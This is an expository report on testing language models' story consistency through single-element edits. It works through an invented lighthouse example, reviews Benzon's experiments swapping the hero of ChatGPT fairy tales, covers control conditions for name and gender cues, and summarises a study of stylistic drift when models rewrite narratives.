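# Before-and-after edits as a test of consistency in language models

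## What a before-and-after edit tests

A before-and-after edit tests whether a language model keeps a text consistent when one thing changes. An experimenter gives the model a short text, usually a story, and asks for the same text with one element altered, such as the hero or the season. The experimenter then compares the two versions to see what else changed. The literary scholar William Benzon used this method in *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023), swapping the key characters of short tales.

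In this report, the source text is the text before the edit, and the rewrite is the text the model produces. The target edit is the one change the experimenter asks for. A text is consistent if its statements do not contradict each other, given ordinary knowledge and the rules of the story's world, which may allow for talking wolves. Consistency is much narrower than quality, since a dull story can still be consistent.

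### How a language model writes

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and most English tokens are close to whole words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. If it picks "all", the network runs again on the longer phrase, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response. A setting called temperature controls how readily the program picks less probable tokens.

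Two runs on the same request can therefore differ at the first word. With the probabilities above, 56 runs in 100 would continue with something other than "all", and the rest of the text would depend on that word.

The network's context is everything it can take into account when it computes the next token. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, defines the context to include the user's messages, the earlier turns of the conversation, the response itself as it grows, and any "thinking" text that the model writes before its answer. Several Claude models have room for a million tokens. Anthropic warns that recall gets worse as the context fills, but an eight-sentence story and its rewrite come to perhaps three hundred tokens, so lack of room cannot explain a wrong detail in the rewrite.

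When a model starts the sixth sentence of a rewrite, its context contains the source text, the instruction and the first five sentences of the new version. At most points, the most likely continuation is presumably the matching sentence of the source text. The test depends on the few points where the instruction should make something else more likely. A model that writes the new version directly cannot correct a sentence it has already produced, but a model that writes thinking text first can draft and check the sentence there.

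### Which sentences have to change

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) sets out a still useful version of the task. In one of its five-sentence stories, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to be a vampire and gets a black cape. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the cape should change to something like a brown sweater, but he should still love Halloween. The people who wrote the altered sentences had to ensure that each one made at least one of the story's last three sentences no longer fit. Otherwise, a model could be right by copying the ending word for word. Other people then fixed the endings with as few edits as they could, because anything that doesn't depend on the altered event should stay the same.

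By the same reasoning, the sentences of any source text fall into three classes. A required change is one that must be made for the text to stay consistent after the target edit. An optional change is one that the target edit permits but does not require. Protected text is any sentence that the target edit gives no reason to change. Suppose an invented story is about a lighthouse keeper with good eyesight, and the target edit makes her blind.

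| | Source text | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta had kept the lighthouse on Gull Rock for nineteen years. | Protected text |
| 2 | Her eyesight was as sharp as it had been at twenty. | Target edit: "She had been blind since birth." |
| 3 | The supply boat brought bread and paraffin every second Friday. | Protected text |
| 4 | One evening in March she saw a trawler drifting towards the reef. | Required change |
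| 5 | The tide was still rising. | Protected text |
| 6 | She knew the boat by its green hull and radioed its name to the coastguard. | Required change |
| 7 | Then she took a lantern and went down to the landing stage. | Optional change |
| 8 | The lifeboat brought all six men ashore before midnight. | Protected text |

Sentence 4 is easy to catch because "saw" almost directly contradicts "blind". Sentence 6 contains no word for seeing, so a reader notices the conflict only by knowing that people tell a green hull from a red one by eye. The lantern in sentence 7 is no use to Marta, but the crew could find her by it, so a model may keep it, drop it or explain it without error.

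Sentence 1 can stand because nothing in the story rules out a blind woman holding the post, and she could work a lamp and a radio by touch. Some readers will disagree, and an experimenter who does should change the label before giving the story to any model. The labels also depend on the exact target edit. If it had made Marta short-sighted instead of blind, sentence 4 could stand, since she might own glasses.

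A good rewrite looks like this:

> Marta had kept the lighthouse on Gull Rock for nineteen years. She had been blind since birth. The supply boat brought bread and paraffin every second Friday. One evening in March she heard a trawler's engine cut out close to the reef. The tide was still rising. She knew the boat by the knock of its engine and radioed its name to the coastguard. Then she took a lantern and went down to the landing stage. The lifeboat brought all six men ashore before midnight.

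A model might instead produce the same text except for its sixth sentence, which still reads: "She knew the boat by its green hull and radioed its name to the coastguard." The model changed the verb of sight but kept the green hull, a leftover from the source text that no longer fits the rewrite.

A third rewrite goes wrong in the opposite direction:

> For nineteen years Marta had tended the lonely light on Gull Rock by touch alone. She had been blind since birth. Her faithful dog, Bosun, met the supply boat whenever it came. One stormy evening she heard cries from the reef. The wind tore at her shawl. She rang the great bell until the coastguard answered. She waited on the landing stage, leaning on her white cane. By dawn the men were safe, and they never forgot the keeper who saw with her heart.

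This version contains no contradiction, so it would pass a check for consistency alone. But it drops the bread, the tide, the radio and the lantern, though the woman's blindness required almost none of these cuts. The model also removed the trawler, which let it avoid the hard part of the edit, working out what a blind woman could know about the hull.

Repairs can raise new questions. If sentence 5 had put a howling gale over the reef, "heard a trawler's engine" would have needed an explanation. An added explanation can also make a detail that looks like a leftover consistent with the rest of the rewrite. In *Learning from texts* (Beker, Jolles and colleagues, 2016), Dutch students read short passages on thirty topics, each with an apparent contradiction in some versions. One topic was the rulver, an invented animal with brown fur that hunters find hard to spot in white snow. Readers spent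 an average of 2,904 milliseconds on the sentence with the apparent contradiction. When an earlier text had supplied an explanation, such as that the fur turns white in winter, the average fell to 2,685, not reliably different from the 2,619 for versions with no contradiction. Similarly, a rewrite in which Marta's nephew calls out "Green hull!" from the window has no leftover. Scorers therefore have to read the whole rewrite before marking any sentence as inconsistent.

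### The logic of the pair

A language model can make an error on a single text for many reasons, such as an obscure subject, long sentences or a tangled plot. Comparing two nearly identical texts rules out most of these reasons, because something both texts share cannot explain why the model handles them differently.

Linguists have long compared examples that differ in a single element. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that English treats the two sounds as distinct. Researchers test language models on the same principle, using pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one element, where one sentence breaks a rule of grammar. A model gets credit for the rule if it gives the well-formed sentence the higher probability. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure as a standard instrument. *What Can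 String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) excludes the pair "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" because the second sentence has more than one error. A low probability for that sentence could not be attributed to a particular error.

Psychologists of reading extended the idea from sentences to stories. In a 1993 experiment, Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien timed people as they read that Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries. Readers took longer over the order if the story had earlier described Mary as a vegetarian than if it had described her as a fan of junk food. In one passage from *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies* (Stewart, Kidd and Haigh, 2009), a singer starts at either the side or the centre of the stage, a difference of one word. Four sentences later, in both versions, she moves to the centre. Because this later sentence is identical in both versions,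 its wording cannot explain any difference in reading time. Readers slowed down at the phrase when it conflicted with what they had read before.

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave 25 such pairs to six open language models, small ones by present standards. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model finds a passage less predictable. For Llama 3.1 8B, on the original stories in which a character acts against an established trait, mean perplexity at the critical sentence was about 6.5 in the consistent version and 11.3 in the inconsistent one. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to rate the coherence of the original stories out of seven, it gave the two versions 6.24 and 6.01. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did better, with 6.43 and 4.68.

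People show a similar gap. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) asked readers to judge whether each sentence of a short text was consistent with what came before. Readers missed at least 40 per cent of the inconsistencies in all three experiments. Slower reading and a spoken verdict evidently measure different things. A before-and-after edit instead tests what the model writes when it has to act on the changed fact. A model could do that well and still judge the consistency of other people's stories poorly, or the reverse.

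Albrecht and O'Brien wrote both versions of their stories, but in a before-and-after edit the experimenter writes only the source text and the instruction, and the model writes the edited version. The two texts will therefore usually differ in ways that nobody planned, a complication the older experiments did not have. Some of these differences come from sampling. Others are side effects of the request, since a model asked for any kind of rewrite may also polish the prose.

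The experimenter controls the model's input. She asks the model to rewrite the story with Marta, the keeper, as a blind woman, and separately to retell it with nothing changed, a control known as a null edit. If the tide disappears from both rewrites about equally often, Marta's blindness did not remove it. The experimenter can attribute a difference to the target edit only after repeated runs and controls like this one have ruled out chance and side effects.

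### Revising, regenerating and altering the model

People who work with language models use "edit" for several quite different operations, and a result from one does not carry over to another.

The task described so far is to revise a text. The model writes the new version with the source text in its context, so it can copy the parts that should stay but may also copy parts that should change.

In regeneration, the experimenter changes a word in the model's own output and lets the model write the rest again from that point. Suppose a model wrote the lighthouse story, and the experimenter replaces sentence 2 and deletes everything after it. The green hull is no longer in the context, so if it reappears, the model has generated it anew. If the supply boat doesn't reappear, the model hasn't failed to preserve it. Regeneration shows what a changed word makes likely later in the text, but not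 whether the model can revise. Qin and colleagues in effect used both kinds of input. In some settings the model received only the opening sentence and the altered second sentence, and in others it also received the complete original story. A model given only the two sentences can write a consistent ending, but it can match the original ending only by chance.

Finally, a researcher can leave the text alone and alter the network, changing either its weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its activations, which are the values it computes from the weights as it processes a particular text. Changing the weights affects every later text the model writes, while overriding the activations affects the run in progress. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the context and the activations but none of the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. Researchers often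 call changes to the weights "model editing", which can be confused with the editing of stories.

Work on a model's weights and activations gives direct evidence about mechanism, the internal computation that produces the model's behaviour. Revision and regeneration give behavioural evidence, which comes only from the model's inputs and outputs.

### What it means to track a fact

Saying that a model "tracks" the keeper's blindness means only that its output depends on that fact in the right places. When the fact changes, sentences 4 and 6 change to fit it, while sentences 1, 3, 5 and 8 fare no worse than they would under a null edit.

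The words "in the right places" matter to the definition because a rewrite can change too little or too much. A program that replaced sentence 2 and copied everything else would keep all four protected sentences but make neither required change. The rewrite with the dog and the white cane contradicts nothing but keeps none of the four. One good rewrite doesn't show that the model's text depends on the edited fact, because the model might well have written "heard a trawler's engine" about a keeper with excellent eyesight. The claim is about what happens over many runs, some with the original fact and some with the edited one.

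This definition doesn't require the fact to be stored anywhere. The network might form a lasting record that Marta is blind and use it at each sentence. It might refer back to the word "blind" in the context each time. Or it might rely on common word patterns, since stories about blind people tend to use "heard" where other stories use "saw". Any of these could produce the good rewrite above, though a network relying on word patterns alone would presumably fail to change the green hull more often than the verb.

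## Swapping the hero of a fairy tale: Benzon's experiments with ChatGPT

William Benzon began playing with ChatGPT on 1 December 2022, the day after its release. By the middle of the month it had written him a fairy tale about a singing princess, and most of his experiments start from that tale. He changed the main character and looked at what else ChatGPT changed. He wrote no correct version, unlike Qin and colleagues, who altered an event and had people write correct endings. Benzon first described his method in a blog post, *The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT*, on 8 January 2023.

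### Pairs of myths

Benzon got the idea for his experiments from three stories about heroes that he and a friend, Rich Fritzon, had asked ChatGPT to write. In Fritzon's story, a man kills a dragon with sword and shield. In Benzon's first, Princess Aurora calms a dragon by singing to it. In his other story, a kind-hearted boy named Timmy befriends an abandoned dog, and when the mayor orders it to the pound, Timmy and his friends build it a secret shelter. Each deed suits its hero, and Benzon remarks that Timmy's story would have been incoherent if he had drawn a sword and killed the mayor. Benzon suspected that conventional ideas about men and women explained all the differences between Fritzon's story and Aurora's.

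The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had compared myths in a similar way in the 1960s, in *The Raw and the Cooked* and the three volumes that followed it. By Benzon's account, Lévi-Strauss started with one myth and compared it with another that was very similar but systematically different. He called the difference a transformation, a term from algebra, and worked through hundreds of myths this way. Lévi-Strauss believed that some constraint governs which elements of a myth can go together. But he could argue for it only by deriving one myth from another, which seemed to imply that they all descended from the one he started with, even though he said there was nothing special about that myth.

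Benzon chose the first difference between the two stories himself, so he could see what else changed with it. Someone who compares two finished myths has to guess which differences caused the others. Benzon could also ask for a hero no traditional storyteller would have thought of, and make the same request twice. He called the result a toy model of the process Lévi-Strauss was trying to describe.

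Causing the transformation has a cost, though: wherever the two stories agree, ChatGPT may simply have copied.

### The prompt

The source text has five short paragraphs about Aurora, a gentle princess with long golden hair, blue eyes and a beautiful singing voice. A dragon terrorises the kingdom, and none of the knights or soldiers can defeat it. Aurora travels for days through cold and snow to the dragon's lair and sings until the dragon is calm. Then she goes home to cheering crowds and lives happily ever after.

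Each of Benzon's prompts told ChatGPT to retell the story with someone else in Aurora's place, then gave the whole story. When the replacement was Henry the Eloquent or William the Lazy, he told ChatGPT to keep to the basic story but make other changes "if you think they are necessary", which is close to asking for only the changes the swap requires.

Benzon worded his prompts differently between experiments. When he used William's story as a new source text, he allowed changes that "help the story", which include optional ones. For a plain Prince Harry, he let ChatGPT make any other changes. For XP-708-DQ, which he expected ChatGPT to take for a robot's name, he gave no such permission and asked only for "a similar story".

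### What changed and what stayed

Benzon's working paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*, contains twelve experiments. Eight replace the hero, Aurora, and four give William the Lazy a new enemy (a witch, a robot, clowns or space aliens). The table covers most of the hero swaps and three more from the January post that he left out of the paper.

| Target edit | What changed | What stayed |
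|---|---|---|
| Aurora to Prince Harry | The singing voice becomes skill with a sword, and Harry beats the dragon in a long fight | The dragon's arrival, word for word; the journey; the hero's return |
| Aurora to Henry the Eloquent | Song becomes speech; the hero's hair and eyes | The dragon's arrival, word for word; the journey; the calming of the dragon |
| Aurora to William the Lazy | William stays in his castle and gives the knights a potion against the dragon's flames | The dragon's arrival, word for word; the rescue and the praise |
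| William to Aurora the Swift | The potion goes, and Aurora defeats the dragon with her sword | The dragon's arrival; the summoning of the knights, who now only cheer |
| William to Aurora the Terrible | The same, with a princess whom everyone fears | The same |
| William to Cruella De Vil | Cruella offers gold and titles instead of a potion | The hero keeps out of danger; the knights kill the dragon |
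| Aurora to XP-708-DQ, first run | The hero is a robot and the dragon becomes a wicked witch | The kingdom, its knights and soldiers; the journey to a lair |
| Aurora to XP-708-DQ, second run | The kingdom becomes a galaxy, the dragon an alien race, the song a peace treaty | The order of events; a peaceful solution |
| Aurora to a giant chocolate milkshake | The dragon becomes a heatwave, the knights ice cream and cakes | The order of events; the build of many sentences |
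| Aurora to a "colorless green idea" | ChatGPT refused | |

William's story is the most impressive of these. Benzon had asked for a lazy prince, and William was too lazy to go himself, so someone else had to defeat the dragon. But ChatGPT had kept the sentence in which the knights and soldiers fail to defeat it. The model added a new incident, the potion, which explains how they could succeed the second time and save the kingdom.

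When Benzon changed William into Cruella De Vil, the potion disappeared and nothing else served its purpose. In the second paragraph, the knights still cannot defeat the dragon. Cruella then promises them gold and titles, and they soon return with the dragon's head. The reward may have made them try harder, but they had been unable to beat the dragon, and gold doesn't protect them from fire. Benzon comments on the switch from potion to reward but not on this gap.

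In the stories of Aurora the Swift and Aurora the Terrible, the knights come along but do nothing except cheer. Benzon wondered whether they were a "hang-over from the source story" and said one example could not settle it. The knights don't contradict anything in the stories, so they are at worst clumsy storytelling, not leftovers.

Benzon doesn't discuss some details that are harder to explain. Both heroines travel for days through cold and snow and approach the lair with a pounding heart, and Aurora the Swift has long golden hair and sparkling blue eyes. These details all appear in the first Aurora story but not in William's, which was the source text for both rewrites. ChatGPT may have taken the phrases from earlier in the same conversation, or it may tend to write them about any princess called Aurora. In the Swift version, the pronoun changes where the two stories were joined, so "she"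 travels for days until "they" reach the lair.

#### The robot and the milkshake

Benzon gave ChatGPT the XP-708-DQ prompt twice, several days apart, the second time at the start of a new session. The first rewrite keeps the fairy-tale setting, and a silver robot with glowing red eyes fights a witch in a kingdom with knights. In the second, the setting changes along with the hero, and the robot crosses asteroid fields and negotiates with aliens.

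A year later, in *Pattern, Conceptual Ontology, and the Well-Turned Story* (2024), Benzon argued that a robot would have been out of place in a fairy tale and that the science-fiction setting made the story more coherent. But the first run did put the robot in a fairy tale, and that version contains no contradictions. The science-fiction setting may well make a better story, but a test of consistency can't count it as a required change.

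The prompt may partly explain even the change of villain in the first run. Benzon used the same "similar story" wording to replace Aurora with a man named Eliezer, and ChatGPT turned the dragon into a giant monster, though a human hero could have faced a dragon. When he asked for "the same story" with Henry and William, ChatGPT left the paragraph about the dragon unchanged. But the freedom to make other changes cannot be the whole explanation, because Harry's prompt allowed any change and ChatGPT made few.

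The milkshake story also came out differently when Benzon repeated it. In the version he first quoted, a heatwave melts the desserts. When he tried again on 1 February 2023, the story had a monster that ruins everyone's mood until Aurora calms it by pouring syrup. In a later comment on the experiment in his working paper, he described the threat as an erupting volcano. The heroine's companions are food in both versions he quoted. The heatwave and the volcano would harm a milkshake, but the February monster is not that kind of threat.

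The February version also shows how hard such stories are to score. Aurora, a milkshake, is "loved by all who drank it" and then sets out on a journey. A scorer can't tell whether this is inconsistent, because the story doesn't establish whether a milkshake can still travel after people have drunk it.

#### Two refusals

The linguist Noam Chomsky made "colorless green ideas" famous as an example of a grammatical phrase that makes no sense. In *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023), Benzon reports that he asked on 17 January for a story with a colorless green idea as its hero, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had no physical properties to use in a story. When he tried again on 12 February, it wrote stories, including a realistic one about Chomsky's work.

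Benzon took the first refusal as a sign of the model's boundary between possible and impossible heroes. That boundary had moved within four weeks, during which OpenAI had updated ChatGPT. A refusal also leaves no rewrite to compare with the source text, so it can't show whether the model could have kept the story consistent.

In another session, Benzon built a fairy-tale world around a girl named Lily, then tried to add a flying saucer carrying a robot named Gort. ChatGPT declined on the grounds of consistency, since Lily's story had not included science fiction before. Yet it had sent XP-708-DQ to fight a witch without objection.

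### The robot that vanished

The clearest failures came from the Eliezer stories. Benzon wanted to know whether ChatGPT would take the name to mean Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. As a hint, he replaced the dragon that attacked the kingdom in the source text with an "unaligned robot", one that does not share human goals, and asked again for a similar story about Eliezer.

ChatGPT wrote a story in which a Prince Eliezer killed a dragon, with no robot in it. Benzon pasted in the robot story again, and this time the prince defeated a dark sorceress. When Benzon asked what had happened to the robot, ChatGPT replied that his story contained no robot, and in the next sentence described how Aurora had calmed a rogue robot by singing.

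On the third attempt, Benzon put the robot into the instruction itself, asking for a story about "Eliezer and an evil robot". This time the robot appeared, and the prince fought it with a sword. On the fourth, he first asked ChatGPT who Eliezer Yudkowsky was, then gave it a version that named the robot 22Y-Q5R-8. ChatGPT wrote about an AI expert who reasons with a system called XJ-3. When Benzon asked what had happened to 22Y-Q5R-8, ChatGPT claimed to have invented that character.

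The target edit in these stories was the hero, and nothing about Eliezer required a different enemy. Most of the text about the robot was therefore protected, but ChatGPT failed to preserve it. An experimenter who looked only for contradictions would have missed this failure. In ChatGPT's defense, "a similar story" need not have the same villain.

Benzon guessed that the model had lost track of which character filled which role in the story, or that something had gone wrong with its handling of the session. The rewrites fit the second explanation better. The first three about Prince Eliezer open with the same paragraph, word for word, which describes his dark, curly hair and piercing green eyes and is not in the source text. ChatGPT was evidently copying its own previous answer, and it may have reused the dragons and sorceresses already in the conversation instead of introducing the robot.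 It could write about a robot villain, since it did so when Benzon asked for one as William's enemy.

Benzon saw another effect of the session when he asked for true stories. Early in one conversation, ChatGPT told him about Malala Yousafzai, the campaigner for girls' education, in a single paragraph. He then asked for stories from other times and places, which were longer. When he returned to Malala, the story about her was longer too.

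### Story grammar, story trajectory and nested probabilities

Benzon was less interested in scoring ChatGPT than in working out what kind of structure could produce these changes. His first answer was a story grammar, a set of rules for the parts of a story and their order. The term comes from the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, when programmers wrote such rules by hand. In *A note about story grammars in ChatGPT* (2023), posted on 15 January, he divided the tales into five slots:

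1. *Donné*, a French word for what the story takes as given at the start
2. Disturb
3. Plan
4. Enact
5. Celebrate

In Aurora's tale, the slots are the princess, the dragon, the journey, the song and the cheering. Each contains smaller slots, such as the hero's special talent, and a new hero changes what fills some of them.

Benzon compared the neural network to a computer and the story grammar to a word processor running on it. Someone fixing a spell checker starts with the program's source code, not the machine instructions. He thought researchers should likewise describe the grammar from the texts first, then look for it in the network's weights.

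By early February he had given up the term, because programmers write a grammar "from above", but nobody wrote ChatGPT's rules, and it contains only the network. He now spoke of a story trajectory, a path through the network's possible activation states that passes through five regions in order. He stressed that the names of the regions were his own.

His third version, in the March working paper, conjectures that ChatGPT's probability distributions for the next token are nested on three levels. The kind of story limits what each segment can contain, the segment limits its sentences, and the sentence limits its words. If Harry replaces Aurora, only a few choices change. If the hero is a robot and the story becomes science fiction, the top level changes, so everything below it can change too.

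Benzon also suggested that ChatGPT might rewrite stories using induction heads, copying circuits that researchers at Anthropic had described. These circuits find an earlier stretch of text that matches the current one and predict that the current one will continue the same way. Benzon thought of rewriting a story as copying with one element exchanged, and as far as he could tell, these circuits should be able to do it. He acknowledged that he could not look inside ChatGPT to check.

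#### What the tables support

The tables do show that one requested change usually came with several others, and that these tended to fit together. The hero's talent in the first paragraph usually matches the way the hero deals with the threat. Benzon had given Henry and William epithets to produce this match, but it also occurred without epithets. ChatGPT gave Harry a talent for sword fighting and then had him fight. It gave the first Eliezer a quick wit and had him talk the monster into calming down. William is an exception, since his "clever jokes" play no part in his victory.

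ChatGPT could produce even a good match without a plan for the whole story. The sentence about Harry's sword was already in its context when it wrote his fight, and the rest could follow from that sentence.

The five slots are weaker evidence than they look. Every completed rewrite has the five parts in the same order, but so did the source text, and a model could keep that order by copying the source paragraph by paragraph, even if it had learned nothing about stories. Benzon partly concedes this in his February discussion, where he suggests that ChatGPT may need only an example and a way to make another like it.

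Stories written without a source text bear more directly on the question. For *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story* (2023), Benzon gave ChatGPT the single word "story" twenty times, and nineteen of the results were about someone who goes out into a magical world and brings home something of value. This shows a strong pattern in how the model builds stories, but it is still unclear whether the pattern takes the form of a grammar, a trajectory or something else. In the same paper, Benzon leaned towards another image, the epigenetic landscape, which biologists use to picture cells developing along branching valleys.

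The working paper's main empirical claim is that how much the story changes depends roughly on how different the new character is from the old one. Harry and the milkshake fit this claim well, but the first XP-708-DQ story fits less easily. The robot travels to the enemy's lair and confronts the enemy in person, just as Aurora did, while William, a human prince, never leaves home. The robot's story would differ more from the original if we counted changed nouns, but William's would differ more if we counted changed events. Benzon counted neither, and he had no measure of how different two characters are.

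The three levels of probability are still conjecture. In any language model, the probabilities for the next word depend on the words before it, so new words after a new hero are not evidence that the distributions are nested. Benzon marked the passages that differed from the source text and said ChatGPT drew on the new story's distribution there, but it drew the unchanged sentences from that distribution too. Testing whether the distributions are nested would require measuring them.

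### Gaps in the design and later work

Benzon presented his experiments as exploration, and they have several gaps as a controlled test. He ran most of the edits only once, and those he repeated gave different results. The model changed while he was working, so the two answers about the colourless green idea may come from different versions. He set no scoring rule in advance, so readers must decide what counts as a change and whether it was needed. An epithet such as "the Lazy" states the trait that the plot should follow, so it tests whether the model can use a given trait, not whether it can infer one. Repeating the runs in fresh conversations, with a fixed model and labels written beforehand, would remove most of these doubts.

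The twenty-story paper was a step in that direction. Benzon compared ten stories from one session with ten stories that each came from a separate session, and he expected more variety in the single session. Two of the ten heroes in the single session were named Elara, compared with five of the ten in separate sessions. He was right to call this a quick look that needed further analysis, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three even if the type of session made no difference.

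In March 2023, Benzon had also tried giving ChatGPT only a first paragraph and asking it to continue the story (*Interactive story-telling with ChatGPT*, 2023). This is closer to regeneration than to revision.

In February 2024 Benzon returned to swapping heroes, with a longer tale about a village girl named Elara who finds a glowing orb in an enchanted forest. ChatGPT moved the story to a futuristic city when he replaced her with Z78-ß∆-9.06Q, and to a kingdom of sweets when he replaced her with a candied kumquat. All three versions have nine paragraphs (Benzon counted seven), and the paragraphs correspond one to one. The village elder Thalia becomes the city's central processor in the second version and a Candy Queen in the third. Benzon asked whether the network keeps the slots of a story in one place and the things that fill them in another, but left the question open.

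The Z78 version also contains one of the clearest leftovers in any of Benzon's experiments. Z78 finds a hologram of "the same enchanted forest from the previous tale". The phrase makes sense only to someone who has read the conversation, because nobody in Z78's city has heard a previous tale.

Benzon was still writing about this work in February 2025, when he posted *ChatGPT: Exploring the Digital Wilderness, Findings and Prospects*. The rewrites described here date from 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI has replaced those versions of ChatGPT several times since. The missing robot shows how a rewrite can fail, but we can't use it to estimate how often a model from late 2026 would make the same mistake.

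## Choosing the change and the control conditions

When Benzon replaced Princess Aurora with Prince Harry, he changed both the hero's name and gender. Harry is also the name of a real prince who served in the army. Any of these differences could explain why ChatGPT gave the new hero a sword. To find out which one did, an experimenter has to vary them separately. She also has to know how much the model changes a story when the edit gives it no reason to.

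### What a new name brings with it

Researchers who study discrimination met this problem long before language models. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which fictitious résumés with equal qualifications drew very different numbers of callbacks depending on the race their names suggested. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews similar tests on language models and warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". A name that signals race also signals social class and familiarity. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, therefore treats any difference it finds as a response to everything the name signals.

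Models infer gender from names much as people do. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that, across 470 first names, the probability a model gave to "female" rose with the share of women among real people with that name. Renaming Marta, the lighthouse keeper, as Martin therefore also changes the character's gender, even if the instruction doesn't mention it.

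That can in turn change the story in ways that consistency doesn't require. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) recounts Lucy and Bamman's finding that GPT-3, an older model, described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) cites a similar finding about nationality: stories about non-Western children lean towards traditional themes.

Isolating even one such cue takes a lot of text. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compared children's stories that 16 models wrote for either a daughter or a son, with the narrator's role and the country held fixed within each comparison. Covering 12 roles and 35 countries, with five stories per combination, took 67,200 stories. The models wrote new stories, so the results show what a gender cue makes a model more likely to write, not how it changes an existing text.

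A famous name implies facts about a character that the text doesn't state. If Marta were renamed Helen Keller, the model would have to infer that the keeper was deaf and blind, whereas "Marta the Blind" would state her blindness directly.

### A ladder of edits

One remedy is to make several edits to the same source text, each changing a different part of the bundle. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models judge the urgency of emergency patients, did this with patient records. The main edit changed both name and gender. A second changed only the gender, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became a male patient with the same name. A third changed only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name. A fourth removed the name and gender but kept the age. The researchers left out pregnancy and other sex-linked conditions because swapping the gender would make no clinical sense.

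Changing only the gender can produce an unusual combination, such as a man called Keisha, and a model may react to the mismatch. A unisex name such as Robin avoids this. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) takes its names from voter records in North Carolina. It uses a 90 per cent threshold to tie a name to one gender and ethnicity, and its unisex names are equally common among men and women.

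For the lighthouse story, a ladder of edits could look like this:

| Edit | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Marta becomes Greta | The name |
| Name and gender | Marta becomes Martin | The name and pronouns |
| Trait only | Marta becomes timid | Nothing |
| Ability only | Marta becomes blind | How she notices the trawler and recognises it |
| Species | Marta becomes a seal | It depends on the rules of the story's world |

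A trait makes some actions less likely without ruling them out, so most of the changes it prompts are optional. A timid keeper can still radio the coastguard, and Benzon's William the Lazy could have ridden to the dragon's lair, complaining all the way. A missing ability rules actions out, which gives the experimenter required changes that she can label in advance for scoring.

A change of species is the hardest edit to label because it may also change the genre. If a character who carries a lantern becomes a seal, a realistic story may turn into a fable, since real seals can't carry lanterns. To keep the genre fixed, an experimenter can start with a fable and replace a hare with a tortoise, which changes the hero's speed but not the rules of the story's world.

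Even the ability edit doesn't perfectly isolate the change in ability, because blindness has its own stock images, such as the dog and the white cane in the overdone rewrite of Marta's story.

### The null edit and "Voice Under Revision"

A null edit, for which an obedient model would return the same text, is needed because models rarely leave a text alone when asked to rework it. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) showed this with 300 personal narratives.

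The narratives averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts, oral histories and written recollections. In March 2026, van Nuenen gave each one to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three different prompts:

- "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
- "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."
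- "Please rewrite the following story."

This produced 2,700 rewrites. He compared them with the originals on 13 markers of style, using an effect size called Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a measure of how much the texts vary. By convention, 0.8 is large. The table gives the averages across the three models for the first prompt.

| Marker | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text taken up by the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
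| Share of function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Richness in words used only once (Honoré's R) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Repetition of words (Yule's K) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
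| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. For example, one narrator's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". The plain request to rewrite had an average effect of 1.16, compared with 1.11 for the request to improve, so the word "improve" did not cause the shift. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the effect by about a third, to 0.76. This instruction sometimes had the opposite effect, as when Claude added "Something inside me shifted" to a plain account of messaging a stranger.

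Several of these habits could mislead someone comparing two versions of a story. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per narrative on average, while Claude split them and added about nine, so the sentences in the two versions may not match one to one. The models also cut words such as "because" and added phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". Without a null edit, an experimenter might attribute any of these changes to Marta's blindness.

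van Nuenen also found that whole-text similarity in meaning stayed high, between 0.84 and 0.90, against 0.22 for unrelated texts. That is reassuring about the gist, but a score for a whole text would barely register a wrong hull. None of his prompts was a strict null edit either, since "rewrite" invites some change. The main experiment made only one rewrite for each combination of story, model and prompt. However, three separate passes over 50 of the stories gave similar results on most markers.

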